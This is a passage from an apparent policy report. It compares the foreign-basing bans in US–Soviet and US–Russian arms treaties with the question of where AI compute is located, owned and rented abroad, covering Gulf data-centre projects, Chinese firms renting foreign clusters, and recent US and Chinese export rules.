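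The Soviet reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. The facility had supported missile submarines for almost thirty years. Asked in parliament in June 1990 when the agreement on Holy Loch would end, the British defence minister Archie Hamilton replied that it had no termination date and would continue for as long as both governments required it, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of parliamentary debates. The American argument had some basis in the text the parties eventually agreed. The Eighth Agreed Statement refers to permanent bases, protects submarine visits to foreign ports, and sets no limit on how long a visit may last. But if no series of visits, however long, counted as basing, the ban would have done little to restrict submarines.

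The two sides never settled the argument, because the United States decided to leave Holy Loch. On 5 February 1991 the British government told the House of Commons that the US Navy was retiring its Poseidon missile submarines early and would not need Holy Loch after the end of the year. The facility would close, probably in 1992 (Hansard, 1991). This fits the American claim that the decision was made "for programmatic, not arms control reasons", but it is not strong corroboration, since the British government was presumably repeating what Washington had told it. The explanation is still plausible, because the newer Ohio-class submarines carried longer-range missiles and operated from bases in the United States without tenders stationed abroad.

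On 31 July 1991, the day the presidents signed START I, Secretary of State James Baker wrote to the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh. Baker repeated that the United States did not regard its operations at Holy Loch as basing. He committed it to withdraw its missile submarines from the loch within five months of the treaty's entry into force, and not to set up a similar arrangement for such submarines. Bessmertnykh replied that the Soviet Union did not base strategic offensive arms outside its national territory, and assured Baker that it had no arrangement like the one at Holy Loch and would not establish one.

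The American commentary describes both promises as political commitments without legal force. The choice of form was deliberate, since the delegations also exchanged seven legally binding letters at the signing, on subjects as narrow as the disposal of used launch canisters. A binding letter on Holy Loch might have implied either that Article V(28) did not already cover the case, which the Soviet side would not have wanted, or that it did, which the United States denied. With political commitments, both governments could keep their own readings of "base" while agreeing on what would happen in Scotland.

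The deadline had no practical effect because the US Navy left in 1992, before the treaty took effect in December 1994. The five months would have run until May 1995.

Submarines could still call at Holy Loch after the facility closed. A week after the announcement, Hamilton told the Commons that no specific American visits were planned but that periodic ones remained possible (Hansard, *Holy Loch*, 1991). In June he said the loch would become a "Z berth", a place for occasional visits by nuclear-powered warships, with no support facilities ashore or afloat (Hansard, 1991). These answers concerned British port arrangements and did not interpret START I, but they come close to a workable test. A submarine that stops at an anchorage and leaves is visiting, but if a tender, spare parts and technicians are waiting there for the next submarine, the place is working as a base, even if no single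 submarine stays for long.

The same test would be useful for AI compute, because an American company could train its models in a foreign data centre for years while keeping its headquarters, its staff and the registered ownership of its chips in the United States. By the reasoning Washington used for Holy Loch, the company's compute would be based at home and only operating abroad. A treaty that banned foreign basing without defining it would leave room for this argument.

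### New START's version of the ban

New START, signed in 2010, put the ban and its exceptions into a single paragraph, Article IV(11) of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The paragraph barred each party from basing strategic offensive arms subject to the treaty outside its national territory. It kept START I's exceptions for submarine passage, aircraft flights and port visits in nearly the same words.

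New START allowed heavy bombers to be "temporarily located" abroad and dropped START I's phrase about purposes not inconsistent with the treaty. The article also omits the thresholds of 30 days and 30 aircraft, and refers instead to Part Four of the treaty's Protocol, which set out when and how each side had to notify the other. The Protocol is a sensible place for deadlines because the two governments could change its technical details through their joint commission without formally amending the treaty.

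New START also moved the ban on transfers from an agreed statement into the main text, as Article XIII, and again exempted existing cooperation, so Britain's missiles stayed outside the ban. It made a larger change to the duty to deal with ambiguity. Under START I, the parties had to discuss a concern about basing once it arose. Under Article VIII of New START, a party that determined that its own actions might lead to an ambiguous situation had to act first, by taking measures to increase confidence, such as giving information in advance. This could settle a matter before it became a complaint, but it depended on a government admitting that its conduct looked suspicious. Article XIII also required consultations, but only about transfers and conflicting obligations.

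The type of aircraft could matter more than the length of its stay. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the treaty's limits stopped applying to a type of heavy bomber once its owner had converted or eliminated the last one equipped for nuclear weapons. The United States finished converting its B-1Bs to conventional weapons in 2011. For years afterwards it flew them from Al Udeid air base in Qatar, and Article IV(11) did not restrict how long they stayed. In April 2016 B-52s took over the mission. The treaty still covered the B-52, so its deployment there had to count as temporary. B-52s kept flying from Qatar for about two years, with units rotating in and out, and the article set no shorter limit on temporary deployments.

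Russia used the exception too. Two of its Tupolev-160s returned to Venezuela in December 2018 and left within a few days.

### What binds the parties since February 2026

New START's basing ban lapsed with the rest of the treaty because Article XIV allowed an extension of no more than five years, and the two governments had already used it. No treaty now stops either country from basing ICBMs, missile submarines or heavy bombers on the territory of a willing ally.

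The one earlier gap lasted fourteen months, from START I's expiry until New START entered into force. It was easier to tolerate because the two governments spent most of that time either negotiating a replacement or waiting for their legislatures to approve it.

Russia's assurance that it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does does not clearly replace the basing ban. The numerical limits were in Article II and the basing ban in Article IV, and a government can stay within the limits wherever it bases the weapons. In the Holy Loch letters, which are still on record, Baker and Bessmertnykh promised not to create such arrangements "in the future" and named no end date. But these promises were political, and they accompanied a treaty that expired in 2009. A government that wanted a submarine facility abroad could easily argue that the promises no longer applied.

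The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 still forbids the United States and Russia to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else, and other treaties still bar such weapons from orbit and the seabed. None of these treaties contains a general ban on a nuclear power keeping its own weapons on an ally's soil. In 2023 Russia announced that it had begun moving shorter-range nuclear weapons to Belarus. New START did not limit weapons of that range, so it would not have prevented the move even if Russia had not suspended its participation that February.

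Host countries can also promise not to accept foreign weapons. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone, forbids its members from hosting foreign nuclear weapons. Cuba joined in 2002, so it could not host a base for Russian nuclear missiles without breaking that treaty, regardless of any agreement between Washington and Moscow.

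## Who owns, hosts, runs and rents AI compute abroad

About 72% of the AI compute that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18% in third countries. Epoch AI's July 2026 figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, so third countries may have roughly 8 million, although the two estimates do not cover exactly the same chips. Local firms own some of this compute and American cloud companies own some, and tenants from yet another country may be using either kind.

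### Shares by location and by owner

Epoch AI estimates where AI chips are mainly from customs records. Factories in Taiwan do nearly all the packaging of advanced AI chips, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so analysts can trace shipments from there. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news story on Epoch AI's data. According to the same story, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. China's share would therefore be nearly twice as large under a treaty that counted chips as under one that counted computing power.

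Customs records are better evidence of where a shipment went than of where it is now. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A chip smuggled this way could easily be counted in Malaysia's total while running in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute there.

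Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI compute by dividing chip sales among companies, using disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. By this estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

That 71% is close to the 72% for the United States as a location only by coincidence. The ownership figure includes the chips that the five companies keep in other countries and leaves out every other American owner, such as SpaceX. If it covered all American firms, it would be higher, and would probably exceed the American share by location. Epoch AI had not matched owners to sites as of early 2026, so the two figures cannot be used to work out how much American compute is abroad. The rankings by location and ownership differ because a Google data centre in Finland, for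 example, raises Finland's share by location and the American share by ownership. A country that attracts foreign cloud companies will therefore rank higher as a host than as an owner.

Ownership and location also differ in the rest of the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Swiss companies held nine positions while Swiss territory hosted one. Vietnamese companies held one position, while Vietnamese territory hosted four. They add that neither company ties nor territorial ties prove that a government controls the activity.

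Cloud companies have also spread AI hardware over far more countries than the national shares might suggest. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a count of 225 cloud regions, or groups of large, linked data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had equipment suitable for training. A treaty with a few powerful parties could therefore affect compute in dozens of states that never signed it.

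Neither ranking covers who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they train on, and Epoch AI assigns it to the cloud companies that rent it to them. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates by user, covering five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Counting users instead of owners would change national totals only where the two come from different countries, as when a Chinese developer rents from a Japanese company.

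### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest AI project outside the United States is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, covering ten square miles. The American and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced that G42, the Emirates' main AI company, would lead a consortium with American partners. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster.

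The cluster is on Emirati land, and its builder is Khazna, an Emirati subsidiary of G42. G42 is formally private but close to the state, since Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls it, is the national security adviser and the president's brother. American companies are to run the cluster. OpenAI named itself and Oracle as operators in its 2025 announcement, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user. Nvidia supplies the GB300 chips. It is less clear who will own them once they are installed, which would matter a good deal under a treaty that counted by owner.

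By December 2026, Khazna had finished two buildings, which will provide the first 200 megawatts, and the facility was entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The two buildings account for 4% of the campus's planned capacity, and they were not yet in service because engineers still had to test the power, cooling and equipment. Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to Nagraj (2026), *UAE–US AI Campus*.

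The remaining 96% may not be built in the form the presidents saw. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates were revising the plan after the war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new design replaces the single campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. A treaty would then have to cover several sites that are less visible than the single campus.

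Chip supply depended on approval from Washington, which came in stages. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The first large approval for G42 was much smaller. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company.

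The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could take about 64,000 chips, nearly twice the 35,000 approved in November, and all 5 gigawatts could take about 1.6 million. These rough estimates assume about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking. That figure is calculated from Humain's latest plan with Nvidia, which pairs about 27,000 chips with up to 84 megawatts.

In July 2026 the United States removed that constraint, at least temporarily. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, G42 can now buy chips without individual licences for at least nine months, and the change also lifted limits on American companies planning data centres in the Emirates, such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

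The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 plans to become an American company, owned mainly by American investors. If that happens, G42's home state will change from the United Arab Emirates to the United States while its buildings, chips and staff stay in Abu Dhabi. If a treaty counted compute by the owner's headquarters, a change in share ownership could move a large cluster from one country's total to another's.

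Microsoft is a better example of American compute that already runs in the Emirates. It said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 is an older chip with about a third of an H100's computing power, so the first batch is equivalent to only about 7,000 H100s. Microsoft also owns part of G42, having invested $1.5 billion in 2024, so even the American tenant and the Emirati landlord are not fully separate.

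### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which launched it in May 2025. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre that Humain would develop with his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. At 3.1 kilowatts a chip, 600,000 chips would need almost 1.9 gigawatts. That is about the capacity Humain has said it wants by 2030, so the purchase is better understood as a plan for the decade than as an order.

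The firmer numbers are smaller. The November approval covered up to 35,000 chips, enough for the 27,000 in the plan with Nvidia. Hancock reports that this programme was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from the middle of 2027. Humain said in 2025 that its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open in early 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, but it's unclear how much of that is working. The best-documented running cluster is an older one in Dammam, where the American chipmaker Groq installed about 19,000 of its own chips with a subsidiary of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Those chips are meant for running finished models, not training them, so a treaty that covered only training clusters would not apply to them.

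In the planned xAI centre, the host and the main developer would be Saudi, the tenant would be American, and Nvidia would make the chips. It is harder to establish who would own the chips and who would run the site day to day. A government would need to see the contracts to fill in a treaty declaration for the site.

Qatar is at an earlier stage. Its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company called Qai, which in December 2025 announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and elsewhere. According to some accounts, the United States has also granted Qatar an allowance of about 300,000 advanced chips, split between a Qatari firm and sites run by American companies. The split is plausible because the preliminary Emirati agreement had a similar one, but the number is hard to trace to an official announcement and should carry little weight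 until a government confirms it. At the Saudi ratio of power to chips, 300,000 chips would need more than 0.9 gigawatts.

The Gulf projects all depend on one supplier, Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and should survive his departure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but monitor more closely how customers use its chips. If both are right, fewer projects will be announced, and mostly for that reason the gap between announced and installed capacity may narrow.

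### Chinese firms as tenants

American firms use compute in the Gulf with Washington's approval. Chinese firms have used foreign data centres because US export controls stop them from importing the best Nvidia chips. Epoch AI noted in its study of smuggling that renting the same chips in another country was generally lawful as of April 2026, with restrictions on certain uses and users. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. The cases below predate the rule, and some of the contracts may not survive it.

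The clearest example is in Jakarta. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* traced 32 Nvidia server racks, worth about $100 million, to a data centre there where the customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 2,300 in all. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought the racks from Aivres, an American firm partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. Indosat's controlling shareholder is a joint venture between a Qatari company and one from Hong Kong. Indonesian and Qatari inspectors could each argue that their country should declare the cluster, while China, whose company was using it, would have had nothing on its territory to inspect.

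In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a larger arrangement in Japan, in which Tencent, one of China's biggest internet companies, had secured most of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka. Datasection, a Japanese company that had previously worked in marketing data, owned the cluster, and the contract went through an intermediary. In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian firm called Aolani Cloud.

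A Blackwell chip has a little more than twice the computing power of an H100, so these three clusters would total roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. China's own compute at the end of 2025 was around 2 million H100-equivalents, if Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is about a third of it. The named cases would therefore add a modest 6% or so, including a cluster that was only planned. The true amount of rented compute is presumably larger, because journalists have found only some of the contracts. The rented chips were also better than most of those inside China, and each cluster held thousands of them in one place, so the 6% understates their usefulness for training.

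Renting compute abroad can leave little trace in China. In March 2025, according to another *Wall Street Journal* report, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They used the data on the drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Crawford (2026) writes more generally in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, a commentator's newsletter, that Chinese companies can use computing power without taking delivery of any chips.

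The newsletter also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports to the mainland. Hong Kong is Chinese territory with its own customs border. A treaty that defined territory by sovereignty, as START I did, would count those chips as China's, but a count based on mainland customs records would miss them. A treaty would also have to say whether chips in storage count; SALT II counted stored launchers.

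Host governments may not know what their data centres contain. In December 2026 Malaysia asked the United States which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complaining to parliament that his officials lacked the records to enforce American rules. An attribution rule that made the host answerable for every cluster on its soil would have been hard to apply in Malaysia at first, because the foreign supplier had a more complete list of customers than the government did.

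### What firms and hosts get from the arrangement

Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the economics of data centres and concludes that how soon a site can get power matters most, ahead of tax breaks and energy prices. Cheap energy is the usual explanation for why American firms locate data centres in the Gulf. Speed matters more because chips lose value quickly and a hall waiting for a grid connection earns nothing. A country that can approve and connect a site quickly therefore has an advantage over one with cheaper electricity but a long wait for a connection.

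The record in Abu Dhabi only partly fits this. Nineteen months passed between the unveiling and the completion of the first two buildings, with a war in between. xAI equipped its first big cluster in Memphis in about four months in 2024, although it started with an existing factory. On speed alone, American developers had good reasons to stay at home. Gulf capital is probably a major reason for building in the Gulf. State-backed companies are willing to pay for land, buildings and perhaps chips, so an American tenant can expand without raising all the money itself. Local demand is another reason, since some governments and banks want their data to stay in the country, and a nearby data centre answers users' requests with less delay.

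Chinese firms care about these things too, and ByteDance has many users in Southeast Asia. But the simplest explanation for why they rent Blackwells in Jakarta and Osaka is that they cannot import the chips, and neither city has an obvious advantage in cheap power. A treaty that applied one rule to all offshore compute would not distinguish firms that went abroad because their government encouraged it from firms that went abroad to get around another government's controls.

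The Gulf states want more than rent from hosting AI compute. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as something the Emirates could export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. This business is attractive to an oil producer because it turns local energy into a product that can be exported by cable. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, writes Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

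Hosting also brings a closer relationship with Washington. The July 2026 decision that freed G42's chip purchases came with licence-free access to certain military goods and ended restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes. The US government presented it as recognition of Emirati help in the war with Iran. In return, the Emirates promised to match their investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. A later treaty that forced American firms to leave the Gulf would therefore undo part of this security bargain.

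Some Americans doubt that the bargain is a good one. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, said the Emirates' record as a partner did not prove that they could keep a data centre secure. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, favoured continued partnership with both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to stop either from overtaking America in compute. That concern only makes sense if compute in the Gulf might one day serve the host instead of the tenant, which is one reason to count compute by location.

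Malaysia shows how exposed a host can be when another country controls the chips. Executives cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) said that by mid-November 2026, with new American controls in prospect, banks had stalled about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres.

### Five sites compared

In four of the five arrangements below, the main tenant comes from a different country than the host. The exception is Microsoft's cloud in the Emirates, which serves customers from several countries, including local ones. At the two Asian sites, only the tenant is foreign. The table gives the nationality of the company in each role, based on where it is headquartered.

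| Site | Host state | Chip owner | Operator | Main tenant | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | UAE | Unclear | US, with UAE | US (OpenAI) | First 200 MW built, in commissioning |
| Microsoft cloud, UAE | UAE | US | US | Several countries | Running |
| Humain and xAI centre | Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Unclear | US (SpaceX) | Planned |
| Indosat cluster, Jakarta | Indonesia | Indonesia | Indonesia | China (INF Tech) | Installed by late 2025 |
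| Datasection cluster, Osaka | Japan | Japan | Japan | China (Tencent) | Under contract by late 2025 |

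## Rules and treaty proposals that limit AI compute by place

No treaty in force limits where AI compute can be located. The nearest equivalents are the export rules of the United States and, more recently, China. An American export rule can affect a data centre in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi because the buyer needs American chips and will want more of them later. But the US government can change such a rule at any time, and has done so several times since January 2025.

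### The Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, came closer than any other export rule to limiting AI compute by location. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The White House, in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential that "we do not offshore this critical technology".

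The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. All other countries fell in between, including the Gulf states, India and more than half of NATO's members, such as Poland and Portugal.

The rule gave each country in the middle group a national allocation, measured in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

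A company from the first group could exceed these allocations if it applied for approved status and met strict security standards. It then did not need a separate licence for each shipment, but it had to keep its compute within certain shares. The table applies these shares to an American company with a million identical chips.

| Where the chips are | Share of the company's compute | Number of chips |
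|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies together | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company would have needed at least four host countries to place all 250,000 chips in the middle group, since three could take only 210,000. A Japanese company with the same status would have faced the 75% and 7% limits but would not have had to put any chips in the United States.

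A limit set as a share of a company's chips rises and falls with the company's worldwide total. To place 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi instead of 70,000, the American company would have had to expand its total to about 1.43 million, adding roughly 400,000 chips elsewhere to be allowed 30,000 more in the Emirates. If it had instead scrapped 200,000 old chips in Texas, its ceiling in the Emirates would have dropped to 56,000, and its 70,000 chips there would have exceeded the limit even though it had shipped no new ones.

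The 7% ceiling applied to each company separately, so it did not cap the host's total. Five American companies with a million chips each could have put 350,000 in the Emirates. The percentage limits required each company to keep most of its compute in friendly countries, which fits the White House's aim. They would have done little to reassure a rival government worried about the total, because an American company could own as many chips as it liked if it kept enough of them at home.

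The Diffusion Rule also restricted where companies could keep certain models. It required a licence to send a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) abroad if the model was unpublished and had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The 100-day run on 100,000 H100s worked out earlier exceeds that, so the developer would have needed a licence to send the resulting model abroad, even to its own servers. Companies from the first group were exempt for many such transfers.

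These shares never constrained anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), or BIS, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, had given exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, although people often date its rescission to that announcement.

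Industry and several allied governments had protested, and countries such as Poland disliked being placed in a second tier. The law firm Gibson Dunn had told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. The firm was right about keeping chips from China, but the new administration had no interest in worldwide shares.

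It did adopt one much narrower ratio. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exports of a given chip, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States. The limit applies only to new exports, not to chips already installed. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the H200s in storage there would count as exports to China.

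### Approved buyers in the Emirates

In July 2026 BIS loosened the rules for the United Arab Emirates without setting shares or a ceiling. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lists the buyers there who can receive advanced chips without a licence, which everyone else in the country still needs.

Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, qualify, but state-owned companies and government contractors do not. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries also qualify: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies that qualify are G42 and its cloud business, Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then.

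The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. Microsoft could ship 10,000 chips to its Emirati subsidiary without a licence, but if the subsidiary then sold 1,000 of them to a bank in Dubai, that sale would need one. The bank could probably rent time on the same chips without a licence, because BIS has traditionally treated cloud customers as buying a service. Approval does not override separate American restrictions on particular uses and users.

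An unlisted company can ask BIS for approval. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company within another five days. The list could therefore grow quickly, without any foreign government having a say. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications for exports involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is not on the list. START I's exemption for American missile sales to Britain also protected an existing partner, but it was part of an agreement with the Soviet Union, which knew what the exemption covered.

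The two American rules treat a company's nationality very differently, as G42's case shows. As an approved American company under the Diffusion Rule, G42 could have kept no more than 7% of its chips in the Emirates and would have needed to keep at least half in the United States. Under the 2026 rule, it can become American and leave all its chips in Abu Dhabi. A treaty modeled on the Diffusion Rule would have forced G42 to move most of its compute or give up its approved status, while one modeled on the 2026 rule would not have limited offshore compute at all.

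### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in Jakarta and Osaka because American export rules covered shipping chips but not renting out time on them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations.

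In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operated, so the companies could not avoid the rules by buying through them (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to receive Nvidia's advanced chips, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian cloud company.

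The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November, covers rental as well. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. Much the same concern led to the non-circumvention clause in SALT II, but BIS defined the forbidden conduct, which the SALT negotiators had avoided doing.

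A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant" volume of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

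If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 760 of them could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, less than a hundredth of what 100,000 could do. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any cluster suited to training a leading model. Indosat's racks in Jakarta exceed it nearly sevenfold, and Datasection's cluster near Osaka is more than 40 times the threshold.

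BIS anticipated that companies might split the work among several buildings. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s at each of three sites in Thailand. No single site reaches the threshold of 760, but if the operator has networked the sites to share work and data as a single facility, their 1,500 H100s count together and far exceed it. If the sites belong to three unconnected companies, each may be able to rent out its 500 without a licence. The developer would lose the fast connections it needs for large training runs but could still use the chips to run finished models.

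The rule also covers changes in use after delivery. If a Japanese operator bought 5,000 chips to serve local banks, lost those customers and then wanted to offer the chips to a company in Shenzhen, it would need an American licence, even though the chips would not move and the original sale was lawful. A later owner who had no part in that sale would also need one.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against those that continue without one. This gives operators that expect to replace their chips every few years a strong reason to comply, but matters less to those that plan to run their present chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable,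 so operators may dispute that they needed permission all along.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. ByteDance could therefore run TikTok's recommendations on the chips it planned to use in Malaysia without triggering this licence requirement. The requirement would apply if it used the same chips to train a language model, so enforcing it depends on knowing what the tenant is running.

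Part of the November rule still depends on place. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian company would therefore need a licence for the chips in its data centre in southern Malaysia, while Microsoft would not need one for an identical data centre serving the same local customers. BIS also said it would consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, which puts pressure on host countries that never agreed to the rule.

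The headquarters test suits rented compute better than a count by location because it covers the company that benefits from the chips. But a company can change where it is headquartered. G42 has an incentive to become American, and a Chinese developer now has an incentive to move its headquarters to Singapore. BIS therefore requires sellers and data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership, but a founder who really emigrates with the business would be hard to classify.

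### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of such a model through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

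The location of the model therefore matters more than the location of the user. A Chinese developer could serve customers in Jakarta from a data centre in Guizhou without an export licence, but it would need one to copy a restricted model onto servers in Jakarta to give them faster answers. This is nearly the reverse of the American rule of November, which can require a licence for renting computing remotely even though nothing crosses a border.

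One cluster could fall under both US and Chinese rules. If Tencent wanted to run a restricted model on the chips it rents near Osaka, the chips' Japanese owner might need US permission because Tencent is Chinese, and Tencent might need Chinese permission because the model would leave China. The Japanese government would have no formal part in either decision.

Training a model abroad would be harder to classify as an export than copying one there. The four engineers who carried hard drives from China to Malaysia in 2025 took only data, and the model was trained in Malaysia, so the model itself was not exported from China. Beijing could still regard the training methods as exported technology, especially if they were on its list.

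China's commerce ministry does not seem to want to confine Chinese compute to China. It proposed simplified licensing for Chinese companies that operate their own computing centres overseas, and it said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. This exemption matters a great deal because China's leading developers publish many of their models, which companies anywhere could download and run without Chinese government approval.

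The AI items are part of a wider revision that also covers biotechnology and solar power. It would add 14 technologies to China's list of prohibited exports and 26 to its list of restricted exports, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry called this routine management aimed at no particular country. The timing casts some doubt on that, because Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules.

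### Draft treaties

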